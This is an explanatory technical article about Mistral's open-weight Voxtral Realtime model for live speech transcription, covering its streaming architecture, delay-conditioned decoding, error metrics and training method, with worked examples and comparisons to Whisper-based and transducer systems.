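# Voxtral Realtime: Mistral's open-weight model for live speech transcription

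## What is Voxtral Realtime, and why is live transcription hard?

Voxtral Realtime is an artificial intelligence model that turns speech into text while the speaker is still talking. The French company Mistral released it on 4 February 2026. It has 4.4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it transcribes 13 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Users can download it and run it on their own hardware. Its only task is transcription, which researchers call automatic speech recognition (ASR). It does not translate, summarise or answer questions about what someone said.

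### The release and the Voxtral family

Mistral released two models that day under the joint name Voxtral Transcribe 2. Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 transcribes finished recordings. Mistral offers it through an API, where customers' software sends audio to Mistral's servers and gets text back, and also in its own web apps and in private installations for companies, but not as a public download. Voxtral Realtime transcribes live audio. According to the launch announcement, *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound*, Mistral offered it through the API and also put its weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

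A model has open weights when anyone may download and run its parameters, also called weights. Voxtral Realtime's weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Open weights do not imply open training data. The technical report, *Voxtral Realtime* (Liu, Ehrenberg, Lo and colleagues, 2026), describes the data as "a large-scale dataset spanning 13 languages" and gives little further detail.

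The download is officially named Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime-2602, where 4B is the rounded parameter count and 2602 stands for February 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound*, gave its size as 8.87 gigabytes, about what 4.4 billion parameters take up at two bytes each. He also tried the public demo, speaking quickly and using jargon such as "Django" and "WebAssembly", and saw the correct words appear within moments. The model card that accompanies the download, Mistral's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 2602*, has one line that mentions "dozens of languages" but elsewhere gives the number as 13. The technical report also gives 13, and that is the number to rely on.

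Mistral had first used the Voxtral name seven months earlier, on 15 July 2025, when it released its first models that accept audio (Willison, 2025, *Voxtral*). The two models, Mini and Small, were also under Apache 2.0 and were closer to chatbots than to dictation software. Liu, Ehrenberg, Lo and colleagues (2025, *Voxtral*) trained them to answer questions about recordings of up to 40 minutes, summarise the recordings, and trigger functions in other programs from a spoken request. The models could also transcribe, and Mistral's API offered a version of Mini tuned for transcription, as InfoQ's *Mistral Voxtral is an Open-Weights Competitor to OpenAI Whisper* reported.

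Transcribe 2 followed in February 2026 and narrowed the purpose to transcription. In March, Mistral released a model that reads text aloud, described in *Voxtral TTS* (Bounhar, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026). The next generation, Voxtral 3, launched on 20 October 2026 (Le Recul, *Voxtral 3*, 2026). The first generation covered nine languages, the second 13 and the third 53 (Mistral, *Voxtral Transcribe 3*). But Mistral did not offer Voxtral 3 for download (Bartlett, *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, 2026), so the February release, Voxtral Realtime, remained the newest Voxtral for live transcription that users could run independently of Mistral. Mistral's Hugging Face page has shown 1.33 million downloads for Voxtral Realtime, against 46,800 for the 2025 Voxtral Small.

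### Encoders, decoders and tokens

Speech models like Voxtral have two main parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each short slice of audio, called a frame, into a list of numbers that represents the sound. The decoder is a language model, like those used in chatbots, and it produces the text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a special symbol. Each token depends on the encoder's output and the tokens before it, so the decoder can use context to choose between words that sound alike. In Voxtral Realtime, the encoder has 970 million parameters and the decoder has 3.4 billion. The remaining parameters are in a small adapter between them.

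Most speech recognition software was designed for offline transcription, also called batch transcription, which starts once the whole recording is available. The 2025 Voxtral is an example. Its encoder comes from Whisper, a widely used open speech recognition model from OpenAI, and works on blocks of exactly 30 seconds, so a three-second clip gets 27 seconds of padding. Mistral's researchers tried removing the padding. English accuracy hardly changed, but the French error rate rose by about half a percentage point, so they kept the padding.

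Whisper's encoder is bidirectional within a block, so its representation of the sound at second 5 draws on second 20 as well as second 1. This helps a great deal when the whole block has already been recorded, but streaming transcription has to produce text for second 5 before second 20 has arrived.

### Counting errors

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the transcript with the correct text, using the fewest possible edits, and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). The rate is then

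WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words in the correct text.

Suppose someone says "please move the meeting with Anna to nine on Thursday" and the system writes "please move meeting with Hannah to nine am on Thursday". It has dropped "the", replaced "Anna" with "Hannah" and added "am". Three errors for ten spoken words give a WER of 30%, even though a reader would grasp most of the transcript. Because extra words count as errors, the WER can exceed 100%. If a speaker says only "yes" and the system writes "yes I did", the WER is 200%.

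Counting words makes little sense for Chinese and Japanese, which are written without spaces, so Mistral reports the character error rate (CER) for them. CER is calculated the same way as WER, but with characters in place of words. The same error can affect the two rates very differently. Writing "Hannah" for "Anna" counts as a whole wrong word in WER, but as only two added letters in CER if capitalization is ignored.

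A single WER figure doesn't show how errors are distributed or how well a system copes with other recording conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) notes that a WER of 9% on a dictation of eleven sentences could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or one whole sentence missing and the rest correct. The team streamed recordings to eleven live systems, not including Voxtral Realtime. On English read in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same WER, 7.4% and 7.3%. When the same speaker whispered, OpenAI's rate rose to 8.8% and Zoom's to 34.7%, mostly because Zoom's system left out 28% of the words. The whispered set held only 16 messages from one person, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a gap of 26 points is hard to attribute to chance.

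Scoring rules also affect WER. Many benchmarks remove capitals and punctuation and convert numbers to a common form before counting errors. Mansoor and colleagues left numbers as written, so "seven" in place of "7" counted as an error. When they also scored capitals and punctuation, the WER range on quiet English rose from 3.9–13.6% to 8.8–22.8%. Two WER figures are comparable only if they are based on the same recordings and clean-up rules.

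### Committing before the sentence is over

The first three words of "I need four chairs" and "I need for you to sign this" sound nearly the same, and only the words that follow show whether the third is "four" or "for". An offline system has the rest of the sentence when it makes that choice. A streaming system can output a word immediately and risk an error, or it can wait for more audio, which delays the transcript for the user.

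Some products avoid the choice by showing provisional text and correcting it later. *WhisperKit* (2025), a paper on software that runs Whisper live on users' own devices, separates "hypothesis" text, which may still change, from "confirmed" text, which is final. Hypothesis text cuts the apparent delay, but words that keep changing are tiring to read, and a program that acts on them may act on the wrong ones. In the paper's comparison, the transcription service Fireworks tied with WhisperKit for the lowest latency, but WhisperKit's developers judged it undesirable for real-time use because it made so many corrections. OpenAI's API offered no hypothesis text, so it made no corrections, but it had the highest error rate on confirmed text. The developers were testing their own product against rivals, but their two-part score is still sensible, because a system may look fast only because it is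 showing guesses.

Voxtral Realtime handles the problem with a fixed wait that the user can set. Mistral calls this the target delay, or τ (tau), and it is the minimum time between the end of a word in the audio and the start of that word's text. If a word ends two seconds into a recording and τ is 480 milliseconds, the setting Mistral recommends, its text cannot start before 2.48 seconds. At 150 words a minute, the model receives roughly one more word during that wait, which would often be enough to tell "four chairs" from "for you". With a delay of 2.4 seconds, which Mistral suggests for subtitles, it receives about six.

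The target delay is only part of the latency, which is the total time a user waits. Latency also includes the time needed to output all the tokens of a word, do the computation and send data across any network. In its announcement, Mistral uses "delay configurable down to sub-200ms" and "sub-200ms transcription latency" as though they meant the same thing, but setting the delay below 200ms doesn't guarantee that the finished system's latency will be that low.

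### Feeding Whisper in pieces

Before models like Voxtral Realtime, a common way to get live text was to feed a good offline model the audio in pieces. In the simplest version, a program records 30 seconds and then transcribes them, which leaves the user half a minute behind and may cut a word in half.

*Turning Whisper into Real-Time Transcription System* (Macháček, Dabre and Bojar, 2023) presents a much better version, Whisper-Streaming. The program keeps a buffer of recent audio and runs Whisper again on the entire buffer whenever enough new sound has arrived, say one second. It confirms only the opening words on which the latest two runs agree. Suppose one run gives "I need for" and the next gives "I need four chairs by". The program confirms "I need". If the run after that gives "I need four chairs by noon", it confirms "four chairs by", while "noon" stays unconfirmed until a later run.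 Once a sentence is complete, the program trims its audio from the buffer, which stays at around 30 seconds or less. It also passes the last 200 confirmed words to Whisper as context.

Macháček and colleagues tested the program on about five hours of speeches from the European Parliament, in the English original and in the German and Czech of the live interpreters. With at least one second of new audio per run, on a data-centre graphics card, they got these results:

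| Language | WER, offline Whisper | WER, Whisper-Streaming | Average latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.9% | 8.1% | 3.62 s |
| German | 9.2% | 9.4% | 4.37 s |
| Czech | 12.3% | 12.9% | 4.76 s |

The method loses little accuracy, which explains why it caught on, but its latency is a problem. A delay of three and a half seconds may be acceptable for conference captions, while a voice assistant that pauses that long before responding is painful to use.

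Faster hardware would remove only part of the wait. When the researchers simulated instant computation, English latency was still 1.91 seconds, about twice the length of a chunk, because a word is confirmed only after two runs agree on it. Shortening the chunks to half a second in the same simulation cut latency to 1.02 seconds, but raised the English error rate to 9.7% and the Czech rate to 15.8%. The method also repeats work, since each run starts again from the beginning of the buffer.

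*Voxtral Realtime* attributes the loss of accuracy to a mismatch between training and use. An offline model learns from recordings that include the sound after each word. In live transcription, the audio may stop just after the latest word, which the model's training did not prepare it for. The shorter the permitted delay, the more often this happens. Mistral has an interest in this argument because it was selling the alternative, but figures that Macháček and colleagues published more than two years earlier are consistent with it.

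### The neural transducer

The other line of work designs the model for a running stream from the start. Its best-known form is the neural transducer, which Graves (2012) introduced in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Audio and text have different lengths, and nobody marks which sound belongs to which letter. To handle this, Graves added a null symbol to the model's vocabulary, meaning "output nothing". At each step the model either emits the next piece of text or emits a null and moves on to the next audio frame. With a dash for the null, the outputs "c – – a – t" and "– c a – – t" both spell "cat", with different timing.

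Two networks share the work. A transcription network processes the audio and gives every possible symbol a score at each frame *t*. A prediction network processes the text so far and gives every symbol a score after *u* pieces of output. The model adds the two scores and turns the sums into probabilities:

The probability of symbol *k* at frame *t*, after *u* outputs, is exp(audio score of *k* + text score of *k*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all symbols.

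A symbol is likely when it fits both the sound and the preceding text. Training raises the total probability of the correct text, so Graves did not need to know when each letter occurs. For "cat", that total is the sum of the probabilities of every possible placement of the nulls. An efficient algorithm computes the sum without listing all the placements.

The network in this paper could not transcribe speech live, because Graves used a bidirectional transcription network, which runs over the audio forwards and backwards and so needs the complete recording. He tested it only on recognising phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, using a small standard test set. The error rate was 23.2%, compared with 25.5% for an older method without the prediction network.

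Engineers at Google made the design practical in *Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices* (He, Sainath and colleagues, 2018). They built the audio side from layers that run only forward in time, so that an output "cannot depend on future acoustic frames", and trained the system on about 27,500 hours of English voice searches and dictation. Its WER on voice searches was 6.8%, compared with 9.3% for a conventional system for phones. After compression to 120 megabytes, it processed speech on a Google Pixel phone twice as fast as it was spoken. The model cannot use future audio in training or in use, so it avoids the mismatch between the two that affects chunked Whisper.

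The early transducers modeled language poorly. Tested alone, Graves's prediction network guessed the next phoneme wrong almost three quarters of the time. Graves suspected that there were too few transcripts to learn from, and proposed training the network on a large body of plain text first. Rao, Sak and Prabhavalkar (2018), in *Exploring Architectures, Data and Units*, did something similar at Google, starting part of their decoder from a language model trained only on text. But these networks were small. The entire model from He and colleagues had about 120 million parameters, while Mistral wanted to use a ready-made language model with 3.4 billion. To do this, it used Delayed Streams Modeling, a 2025 framework from the research lab Kyutai. The framework keeps the transducer's option of emitting nothing at a given step but uses an ordinary language-model decoder to produce the text.

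## How does it turn a stream of sound into text?

### Delayed Streams Modeling

A language model normally receives all of its input before it starts to write, so for speech it would need the entire recording before it could transcribe the first word. Delayed Streams Modeling (DSM) processes the sound and the text side by side. *Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling* (Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) divides time into 80-millisecond frames and gives each frame one entry for sound and one for text. An ordinary language model can then move along both streams together and predict one text entry per frame. Speech has fewer words than frames, so many of the text entries are a padding symbol meaning "no text here".

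If the streams lined up exactly, the model would have to write a word while the speaker was still saying it. DSM therefore moves the text stream later by the delay τ. With τ counted in frames, the model estimates at each step

P(text entry *t* | audio frames 1 to *t* + τ, text entries 1 to *t* − 1).

This is the probability of each possible token at position *t*, given the text so far and the audio up to τ frames past that position. Zeghidour and colleagues show why the extra audio matters with a puzzle in which the "audio" is a series of coin tosses and the correct output at each position is whether that toss differs from the next one. Without a delay, a model gets half the answers wrong however long it trains, because the next toss hasn't happened yet. With a delay of one step, it can get them all right. No single delay is enough for all speech, because a name may stay ambiguous until much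 later in the conversation.

The fixed rhythm also makes it more efficient to serve many people at once. In a neural transducer, one conversation may be ready to output text just when another needs its next audio frame, and the two operations use different parts of the network. Under DSM, every conversation needs the same operation every 80 milliseconds, so a server can process them as a batch. Kyutai reports that its model can transcribe 400 live streams at once on a single H100, a data-centre graphics card.

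Voxtral Realtime keeps the 80-millisecond frames, the delay and the padding symbol from Kyutai's model, but replaces its audio compressor, Mimi, with a new encoder used only for transcription. Mimi turns each frame into as many as 32 codes, each with 2,048 possible values. It can also turn the codes back into sound, which allowed Kyutai to build a text-to-speech model by delaying the audio instead of the text. Mistral's researchers tested three other design choices separately but not the change of encoder, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

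Mistral also measures the delay from the end of each word, rather than from the start as Kyutai does. If a word takes 700 milliseconds to say and Kyutai's delay is 500, the text is due before the speaker has finished saying it. Under Mistral's rule, the decoder always receives the whole word and then a further τ of audio. The same delay setting therefore makes Voxtral Realtime wait longer, by roughly the length of the word.

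The decoders also have different origins. Kyutai's English model has 2.6 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 4,000 text tokens built from speech transcripts. Mistral started from Ministral 3B, one of its existing text models, and kept that model's vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens.

### From sound to embeddings

Audio reaches Voxtral Realtime as 16,000 measurements a second. The software first converts them into a spectrogram, which records the sound's energy at different pitches. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes an overlapping 25-millisecond slice of sound and measures the energy in 128 pitch bands. Whisper also uses a spectrogram, but it scales the values to the loudest point in the audio, which can't be known in advance during live transcription. Voxtral Realtime uses a fixed reference level instead. The Hugging Face user acceldium points out this difference in *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime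 2602 GGUF*, which explains how to run the model with llama.cpp, a program for using language models on personal computers.

The encoder begins with two convolutions, each of which combines three neighbouring slices, using the same learned weights at every position. Both are causal, meaning that they use only the current slice and earlier ones, whereas an ordinary convolution would also use the next slice. acceldium first programmed them the ordinary way and had to correct this to reproduce the model's behaviour. The second convolution advances two slices at a time, which halves the number of slices. The result is one embedding, a list of 1,280 numbers, for every 20 milliseconds of sound.

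The embeddings then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which updates an embedding with information from other positions according to their relevance, and a small network that processes each position separately. The main differences from Whisper's encoder are in the attention:

| | Whisper's encoder | Voxtral Realtime's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of attention | Earlier and later sound | Current and earlier sound only |
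| Range of attention | A fixed 30-second block | The latest 15 seconds, moving with the audio |
| How it represents position | Sinusoidal: place within the block | RoPE: distance between two positions |
| Parameters | 640 million | 970 million |

RoPE, short for rotary position embedding, suits a stream with no set end because it represents the distance between two sounds the same way in the first minute as in the fortieth. To make training more stable and improve results, Mistral also adopted RMSNorm and SwiGLU, two components that are now common in language models and unrelated to streaming.

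Sources disagree about the encoder's size. Mistral's technical report gives 970 million parameters, and the layer dimensions that acceldium lists work out to the same number. *Voxtral Realtime 4B Pure C Implementation*, by the programmer antirez, gives 0.6 billion, which is close to Whisper's figure.

The encoder never uses future audio, so it doesn't need to revise an embedding when more sound arrives. Only the decoder benefits from waiting. At a delay of 480 milliseconds, it receives six more frames of sound between the end of a word and the time that word's text is due. Those frames can resolve ambiguities that the encoder could not.

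Between the encoder and the decoder is the adapter, a small network of 25 million parameters. It joins four consecutive embeddings into one list of 5,120 numbers and reduces that list to 3,072, the width the decoder works with. One minute of audio therefore produces the following:

| Stage | One output every | Outputs per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 10 ms | 6,000 |
| Encoder | 20 ms | 3,000 |
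| Adapter | 80 ms | 750 |
| Decoder | 80 ms | 750 |

Without the adapter, the decoder, which is by far the largest part of the model, would have to run 3,000 times a minute instead of 750.

### The decoding loop

When a new audio embedding arrives from the adapter, the software combines it with the embedding of the token that the decoder produced at the previous step. Both are lists of 3,072 numbers, and the software adds them position by position. The sum passes through the decoder's 26 layers, which also draw on earlier steps through attention. The decoder then gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Mistral advises setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the software always picks the token with the highest score. That token is the output for the frame, and its embedding is added to the next audio embedding.

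The output can be one of three things:

- [P], the padding symbol, which means that no text is due yet.
- [W], the word-boundary symbol, which means that text is about to start.
- A piece of text.

The software removes [P] and [W] before it shows the transcript. The decoder learned the timing together with the words, so no separate program has to detect speech or decide when a word is ready.

Unlike Whisper-Streaming, Voxtral Realtime passes each frame through the decoder only once and doesn't revise its output, so a mistake in one token can affect the next. antirez wrote a version of the software that can display close alternatives to the chosen token, and its documentation includes a test in which the model transcribed "Voxtral" as "VoxTroll". After "Vox", the decoder scored "T" slightly higher than "tral", and once "T" was in the text stream, it continued with "roll".

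### A phrase, frame by frame

Suppose someone says "Call a plumber" with the delay set to 480 milliseconds, or six frames. "Call" ends 330 milliseconds into the recording, "a" ends at 390 and "plumber" at 830. These timings are invented, and so is the vocabulary's split of "plumber" into "pl" and "umber".

To find out when a word is due, take the frame in which it ends and add the delay. *Look Less, Hear Better* (2026), which describes a reproduction of the method, writes the rule as

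first frame of output = ⌈end of word ÷ 80 ms⌉ + τ,

where the brackets mean rounding up and τ is again in frames. "Call" and "a" both end in frame 5, which covers 320 to 400 milliseconds, so both are due at step 11. "Plumber" ends in frame 11 and is due at step 17. In Voxtral Realtime, [W] takes up the first of these steps and the text follows.

| Step | Audio received so far | Output | Transcript |
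|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 80–800 ms | [P] each time | |
| 11 | 880 ms | [W] | |
| 12 | 960 ms | Call | Call |
| 13 | 1,040 ms | a | Call a |
| 14–16 | 1,120–1,280 ms | [P] each time | Call a |
| 17 | 1,360 ms | [W] | Call a |
| 18 | 1,440 ms | pl | Call a pl |
| 19 | 1,520 ms | umber | Call a plumber |
| 20 | 1,600 ms | [P] | Call a plumber |

"Call" and "a" share one [W] because they are due at the same step. "Call" appears 630 milliseconds after the speaker finishes saying it: 480 for the delay, 70 for the rest of the frame in which the word ended, and 80 for [W]. The last piece of "plumber" appears 690 milliseconds after the word ends. So a setting of 480 milliseconds means a wait of well over half a second, even with instant computation and no network delay.

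In practice the timing is less exact, because the decoder learned the rule only from examples and nothing enforces it. Zeghidour and colleagues found that Kyutai's model stayed within about 300 milliseconds of its target.

In the example, the speaker finished at 830 milliseconds, but the transcript wasn't complete until 1,520. If the recording stops when the speaker does, the decoder has no audio for the remaining steps, so the software adds silence at the end (17 frames in acceldium's version). It also adds 32 frames (2.56 seconds) of silence before the start, which doesn't delay the transcript because the software can process that silence all at once.

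The silence at the start makes transcripts more accurate, especially on long recordings. In Mistral's tests at a delay of 480 milliseconds, it lowered the average WER on long English recordings from 10.98% to 7.73%, and on short ones from 9.10% to 8.47%. *Voxtral Realtime* suggests that the extra positions act as "attention sinks", which the model can attend to when nothing else is relevant, but Mistral's researchers had not tested this. Anyone who writes their own software for the model will get noticeably worse transcripts if they leave out the padding.

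The padding also explains why the decoder takes 760 steps to transcribe a 60-second recording that has only 750 frames. Adding silence at both ends brings the total to 799 frames. acceldium's software fills the first 39 text positions in advance, with a start symbol and 38 padding symbols, which leaves 760 steps for the decoder. antirez reports about the same number for a clip of that length.

A fixed delay holds back easy words as long as hard ones. *X2Streaming-ASR* (2026) describes a system that learns when to wait and when to write instead of using a fixed delay. On a Mandarin test set, its character error rate was 1.53%, with an average latency of 32 milliseconds. When the researchers forced the same model to wait 640 milliseconds after each character, the error rate was 1.58% and the average latency was 401 milliseconds. The comparison is biased towards the flexible approach because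 the model was not trained with forced waits, but the latency gap is so large that a fixed delay probably does waste time on easy words.

### One token per frame

Voxtral Realtime outputs one token per audio frame, which limits it to 12.5 tokens a second, including [P] and [W]. If the speech needs more tokens than that, the transcript falls behind until the speaker slows down or pauses. A transducer, by contrast, can output several tokens before it moves on to the next frame.

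This rarely matters at normal speaking speed. If a word takes an average of 1.5 pieces of text plus one [W], speech at 150 words a minute uses 375 of the decoder's 750 steps per minute. The decoder would reach its limit at 300 words a minute, which only very fast speakers sustain. The limit comes sooner in languages whose words split into more pieces.

Measurements on a similar system also show that the frames leave plenty of room for text. Takagi, Washizaki and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR*, built a smaller model with the same frame length. It waited in 67% of its steps on English audiobooks and in 75% on spontaneous Japanese. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) tested different frame lengths in a system based on Whisper. All the text fitted at one token per 80 milliseconds, but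 at one per 200 milliseconds it would not always fit when people spoke fast. With frames shorter than 80 milliseconds, the decoder needed too much computation to run for many users at once.

The model does almost as much computation when it waits as when it writes. To output [P], the decoder still runs all 26 layers and scores its whole vocabulary, so a minute of silence takes as many steps as a minute of rapid speech. Takagi and colleagues tried to reduce this work with a model that first decides whether to wait, and scores the vocabulary only if it decides not to. This made processing less than 3% faster, because the encoder and the decoder layers still had to run every time. antirez's program uses a simpler method and removes silence from microphone input before it reaches the model.

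Voxtral Realtime may not need [W]. When Takagi and colleagues removed it from their model, the CER on Japanese fell from 7.27% to 6.60%, while the WER on English barely changed, from 6.52% to 6.61%. Each [W] takes a frame that could have held text, so without it each group of words would also appear 80 milliseconds earlier. But their decoder had 0.8 billion parameters and they trained it on far less varied speech, so the result may not hold for Voxtral Realtime.

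### Long sessions

Attention needs more memory and computation as a recording grows, because each new position draws on all the earlier ones. Without a limit, the decoder would have 45,000 positions to store and search at every step after an hour. Voxtral Realtime limits this with sliding windows. In each encoder layer, attention covers the latest 750 embeddings, which is 15 seconds of sound. In the decoder, it covers the latest 8,192 steps, or about 11 minutes. Once a window is full, the software can discard the oldest position whenever it adds a new one, so memory use and computation per step stop growing.

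The drawback is that the decoder loses direct access to anything older. If an unusual name comes up in the first minute of a meeting and not again until the twentieth, the decoder can no longer refer to the earlier spelling and may spell the name differently. Some older information can still reach it indirectly, since each layer builds on embeddings that already contain information from earlier positions.

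Mistral describes the model as capable of "infinite" streaming (the quotation marks are Mistral's). In vLLM, the default limit is 131,072 steps, or about 2.9 hours, partly because vLLM prepares position data in advance. The model card's calculation for changing the limit divides the length of a meeting by 0.8 seconds per token, which is a misprint for 0.08.

There is little evidence of how well the model handles sessions of several hours. For its long-form English tests, Mistral cut hour-long company earnings calls into ten-minute pieces, which fit inside the decoder's window, and the longest recordings in the set were talks of under 20 minutes. antirez's program automatically restarts the decoder if it stalls or ends the transcript too early, and his documentation describes such restarts as normal in long continuous streams. The cause could be the program rather than the model, since antirez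 had tried it on only a few samples and said it still needed testing on very long recordings.

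## How was one model trained to work at any delay from 80 ms to 2.4 seconds?

Mistral trained Voxtral Realtime for 30 delays, one for each multiple of 80 milliseconds from 80 to 2,400. During training, Mistral picked delays at random and gave the decoder the chosen delay as an extra input. As a result, the same weights work for all 30 delays, and users can change the delay without downloading another model.

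### From timestamps to targets

In training, the decoder predicts one token for every 80-millisecond frame. The training software compares each prediction with a target, the token that should appear in that frame. To build the targets, Mistral needed audio, a transcript, and timestamps showing when the speaker said each word. The targets follow the same pattern as the output in the plumber example: [P] until a word is due, then [W] and the word's text.

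Zeghidour and colleagues trained Kyutai's model with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. For each frame, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder gave the target. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and 1% gives 4.6. Frames with a padding target also count, so the decoder learns both what to write and when to write it from a single loss.

The model's training targets depend on when each word was spoken, and Mistral hasn't disclosed where those timings came from. Mistral presents it as an advantage that the model learns when to write each word without forced alignment, in which a program matches a known transcript to the audio to find when each word occurs. That is true when the model is in use, but training still requires word timings. Kyutai used a version of Whisper that outputs a time for each word. For recordings that already had human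 transcripts, its researchers matched Whisper's words to the human ones to transfer the times. *Look Less, Hear Better* used a forced aligner, Qwen3-ForceAligner. Any error in the timings carries over into the targets. If a timestamp puts the end of a word 80 milliseconds too early, the decoder has to learn to write that word with 80 milliseconds less audio than the delay setting specifies.

In *Look Less, Hear Better*'s reproduction, the model learned to stop too soon and left words out when the end-of-text symbol came right after the last word. Adding six frames of padding before the symbol prevented this.

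### Words that share a frame

Short words sometimes end in the same frame as the word before them. Suppose someone says "one of a kind" with the delay set to 160 milliseconds, or two frames. In this invented example, "one" ends 300 milliseconds into the recording, "of" at 410, "a" at 470 and "kind" at 900. Both "of" and "a" end in frame 6, so both are due at step 8. Mistral groups such words behind a single [W]. The alternative is to give each word its own:

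| Step | Target with grouping | Target without grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | [W] | [W] |
| 7 | one | one |
| 8 | [W] | [W] |
| 9 | of | of |
| 10 | a | [W] |
| 11 | [P] | a |
| 12–13 | [P] each time | [P] each time |
| 14 | [W] | [W] |
| 15 | kind | kind |

Without grouping, "a" appears 80 milliseconds later, and a symbol that never occurs in ordinary text separates it from "of".

Mistral's researchers trained the model with and without grouping and tracked the WER on three languages from FLEURS, a multilingual benchmark of read sentences. With grouping, the model learned much faster and ended with fewer errors. They published the results as curves without numbers, so the exact size of the gain is hard to state. They attribute it to grouping keeping the token sequences closer to those the decoder was trained on as a text model, so it can keep using what it learned from them.

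This explanation is plausible, but the effect is surprisingly large. For two words to end in the same frame, the second must last less than 80 milliseconds, which few words other than "a" do. At 150 words a minute, words end 400 milliseconds apart on average. Mistral doesn't report how many words share a frame. Perhaps its software also groups words that come due while the decoder is still writing the previous one, a case that the technical report doesn't address.

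Takagi and colleagues, whose smaller model did about as well without [W], also measured how much of its skill with text the decoder kept. They used perplexity, which expresses a language model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices. On transcripts of English audiobooks, perplexity rose from 59 for the original text model to about 229,000 after speech training with [P] and [W]. Part of the increase came from the decoder giving 56% of the probability to special symbols, but perplexity was still about 50,000 with those symbols excluded.

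The test probably exaggerates the loss, because the decoder received plain text without audio, an input that was absent from its speech training. It may keep much more of its skill when it also receives audio. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Mistral's claim that grouping preserves the decoder's abilities, since Mistral published no such test of Voxtral Realtime.

Takagi and colleagues' alternative model decides whether to wait before it scores the vocabulary, and it keeps the special symbols out of that vocabulary. Its WER on English was 6.17%, compared with 6.61% for the version that had [P] but no [W]. Training used 24.5 gigabytes of memory instead of 64.7 at the same batch size, because the software could skip scoring the vocabulary wherever the target was to wait.

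### Sampling the delay

One recording can provide 30 sets of targets, with the same text shifted by 1 to 30 frames. Mistral chooses among these 30 delays with equal probability, so only a fifth of the training was at the recommended 480 milliseconds or less, and half was at delays above 1.2 seconds.

Mistral no longer recommends much of that upper half. In the original model card, it allowed any multiple of 80 milliseconds up to 2,400. In a later version, it allows multiples up to 1,200, plus 2,400 itself, which leaves out 14 of the delays used in training. Mistral gives no reason for the change in the card.

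The decoder must receive the delay as an input because the correct output depends on it. In the example above, "one" ends in frame 4. At step 6, the correct output is [W] if the delay is two frames, but [P] if it is six. The audio and the text so far are identical in both cases, so without the delay, the decoder could only divide its probability between writing and waiting.

### Ada RMS-Norm

Mistral supplies the delay through a mechanism called Ada RMS-Norm, short for adaptive RMS-Norm. It acts in each of the decoder's 26 layers, just before the feed-forward network, the small network that follows the attention step. At that point, the ordinary RMSNorm brings the position's 3,072 numbers to a standard size by dividing them by their root mean square, the square root of the average of their squares. Ada RMS-Norm then multiplies the result by factors that depend on the delay:

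output = h + FFN(RMSNorm(h) ⊙ (1 + g(τ)))

The symbols mean:

- h is the list of 3,072 numbers for the current position after the attention step.
- FFN is the feed-forward network.
- g(τ) is another list of 3,072 numbers, which the layer calculates from the delay τ.
- ⊙ multiplies two lists position by position.

For a list of two numbers, 6 and 8, the root mean square is 7.07, so RMSNorm turns them into 0.85 and 1.13 (ignoring a learned scale it also applies). If g(τ) is 0.5 and −0.2, the factors are 1.5 and 0.8, and the feed-forward network receives 1.27 and 0.91. A different delay changes the factors, so the network can respond differently to the same audio and text. If g(τ) were zero everywhere, the layer would work as it does in an ordinary text model. The attention step doesn't receive the delay directly.

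To calculate g(τ), the model represents the delay as a list of sine and cosine values, which are similar for neighbouring delays. A two-layer network reduces this list to 32 numbers and then expands it to 3,072. These two steps use 3,072 × 32 weights each, or 196,608 together. Each of the model's 26 layers has its own network, so the total is 5.1 million weights, about 0.1% of the model. If the middle were 3,072 numbers wide instead of 32, the total would be about 490 million. A width of 32 is enough because the network only has to distinguish 30 delays.

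g(τ) also adds little computation when the model runs. It depends only on the delay, so software can calculate it once and reuse it for every frame. In Hugging Face's *VoxtralRealtime* (2026), the documentation for running the model with the Transformers library, the delay is a single whole number of frames, six by default.

Mistral compared Ada RMS-Norm with two other ways of supplying the delay. One was Kyutai's method, which adds an embedding of the delay to the combined audio and text embedding before the first layer. The other put special tokens for the delay into the text stream. Those tokens eventually fall outside the decoder's sliding window, so the software has to keep repeating them. In tests on three FLEURS languages, the two alternatives performed about equally well, but the model learned faster and reached a lower WER with Ada RMS-Norm. Mistral published these results as curves,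 without exact numbers. Ada RMS-Norm probably did better because it gives every layer the delay directly, whereas an embedding added at the start has to remain recognisable through 26 layers.

### Does one model for all delays cost accuracy?

Zeghidour and colleagues at Kyutai found that a model trained with random delays between 0.25 and 4 seconds made fewer errors than models trained with a fixed delay. Mistral published no such comparison, so it isn't known whether Voxtral Realtime is less accurate at each of its 30 delays than a model trained for only that delay would be.

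*Look Less, Hear Better* adds evidence from Voxtral Realtime itself that much of what the decoder learns at one delay carries over to others. The model was first trained in the ordinary way on English at all 30 delays, then with reinforcement learning at 480 milliseconds only. In this second stage, it produced several transcripts of each recording, and training favoured those that scored better than the others. The score rewarded accuracy and included a small penalty for late words. This stage also improved accuracy at the other three delays tested. At 80 milliseconds, for example, the WER fell from 10.91% to 8.76%.

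The same experiment adds to the evidence that a fixed delay wastes time on easy words. The second stage had no fixed schedule, and at 480 milliseconds it cut the median wait for a word by about 0.1 seconds while reducing errors. Some of the original model's wait therefore comes from the targets and isn't necessary for accuracy.

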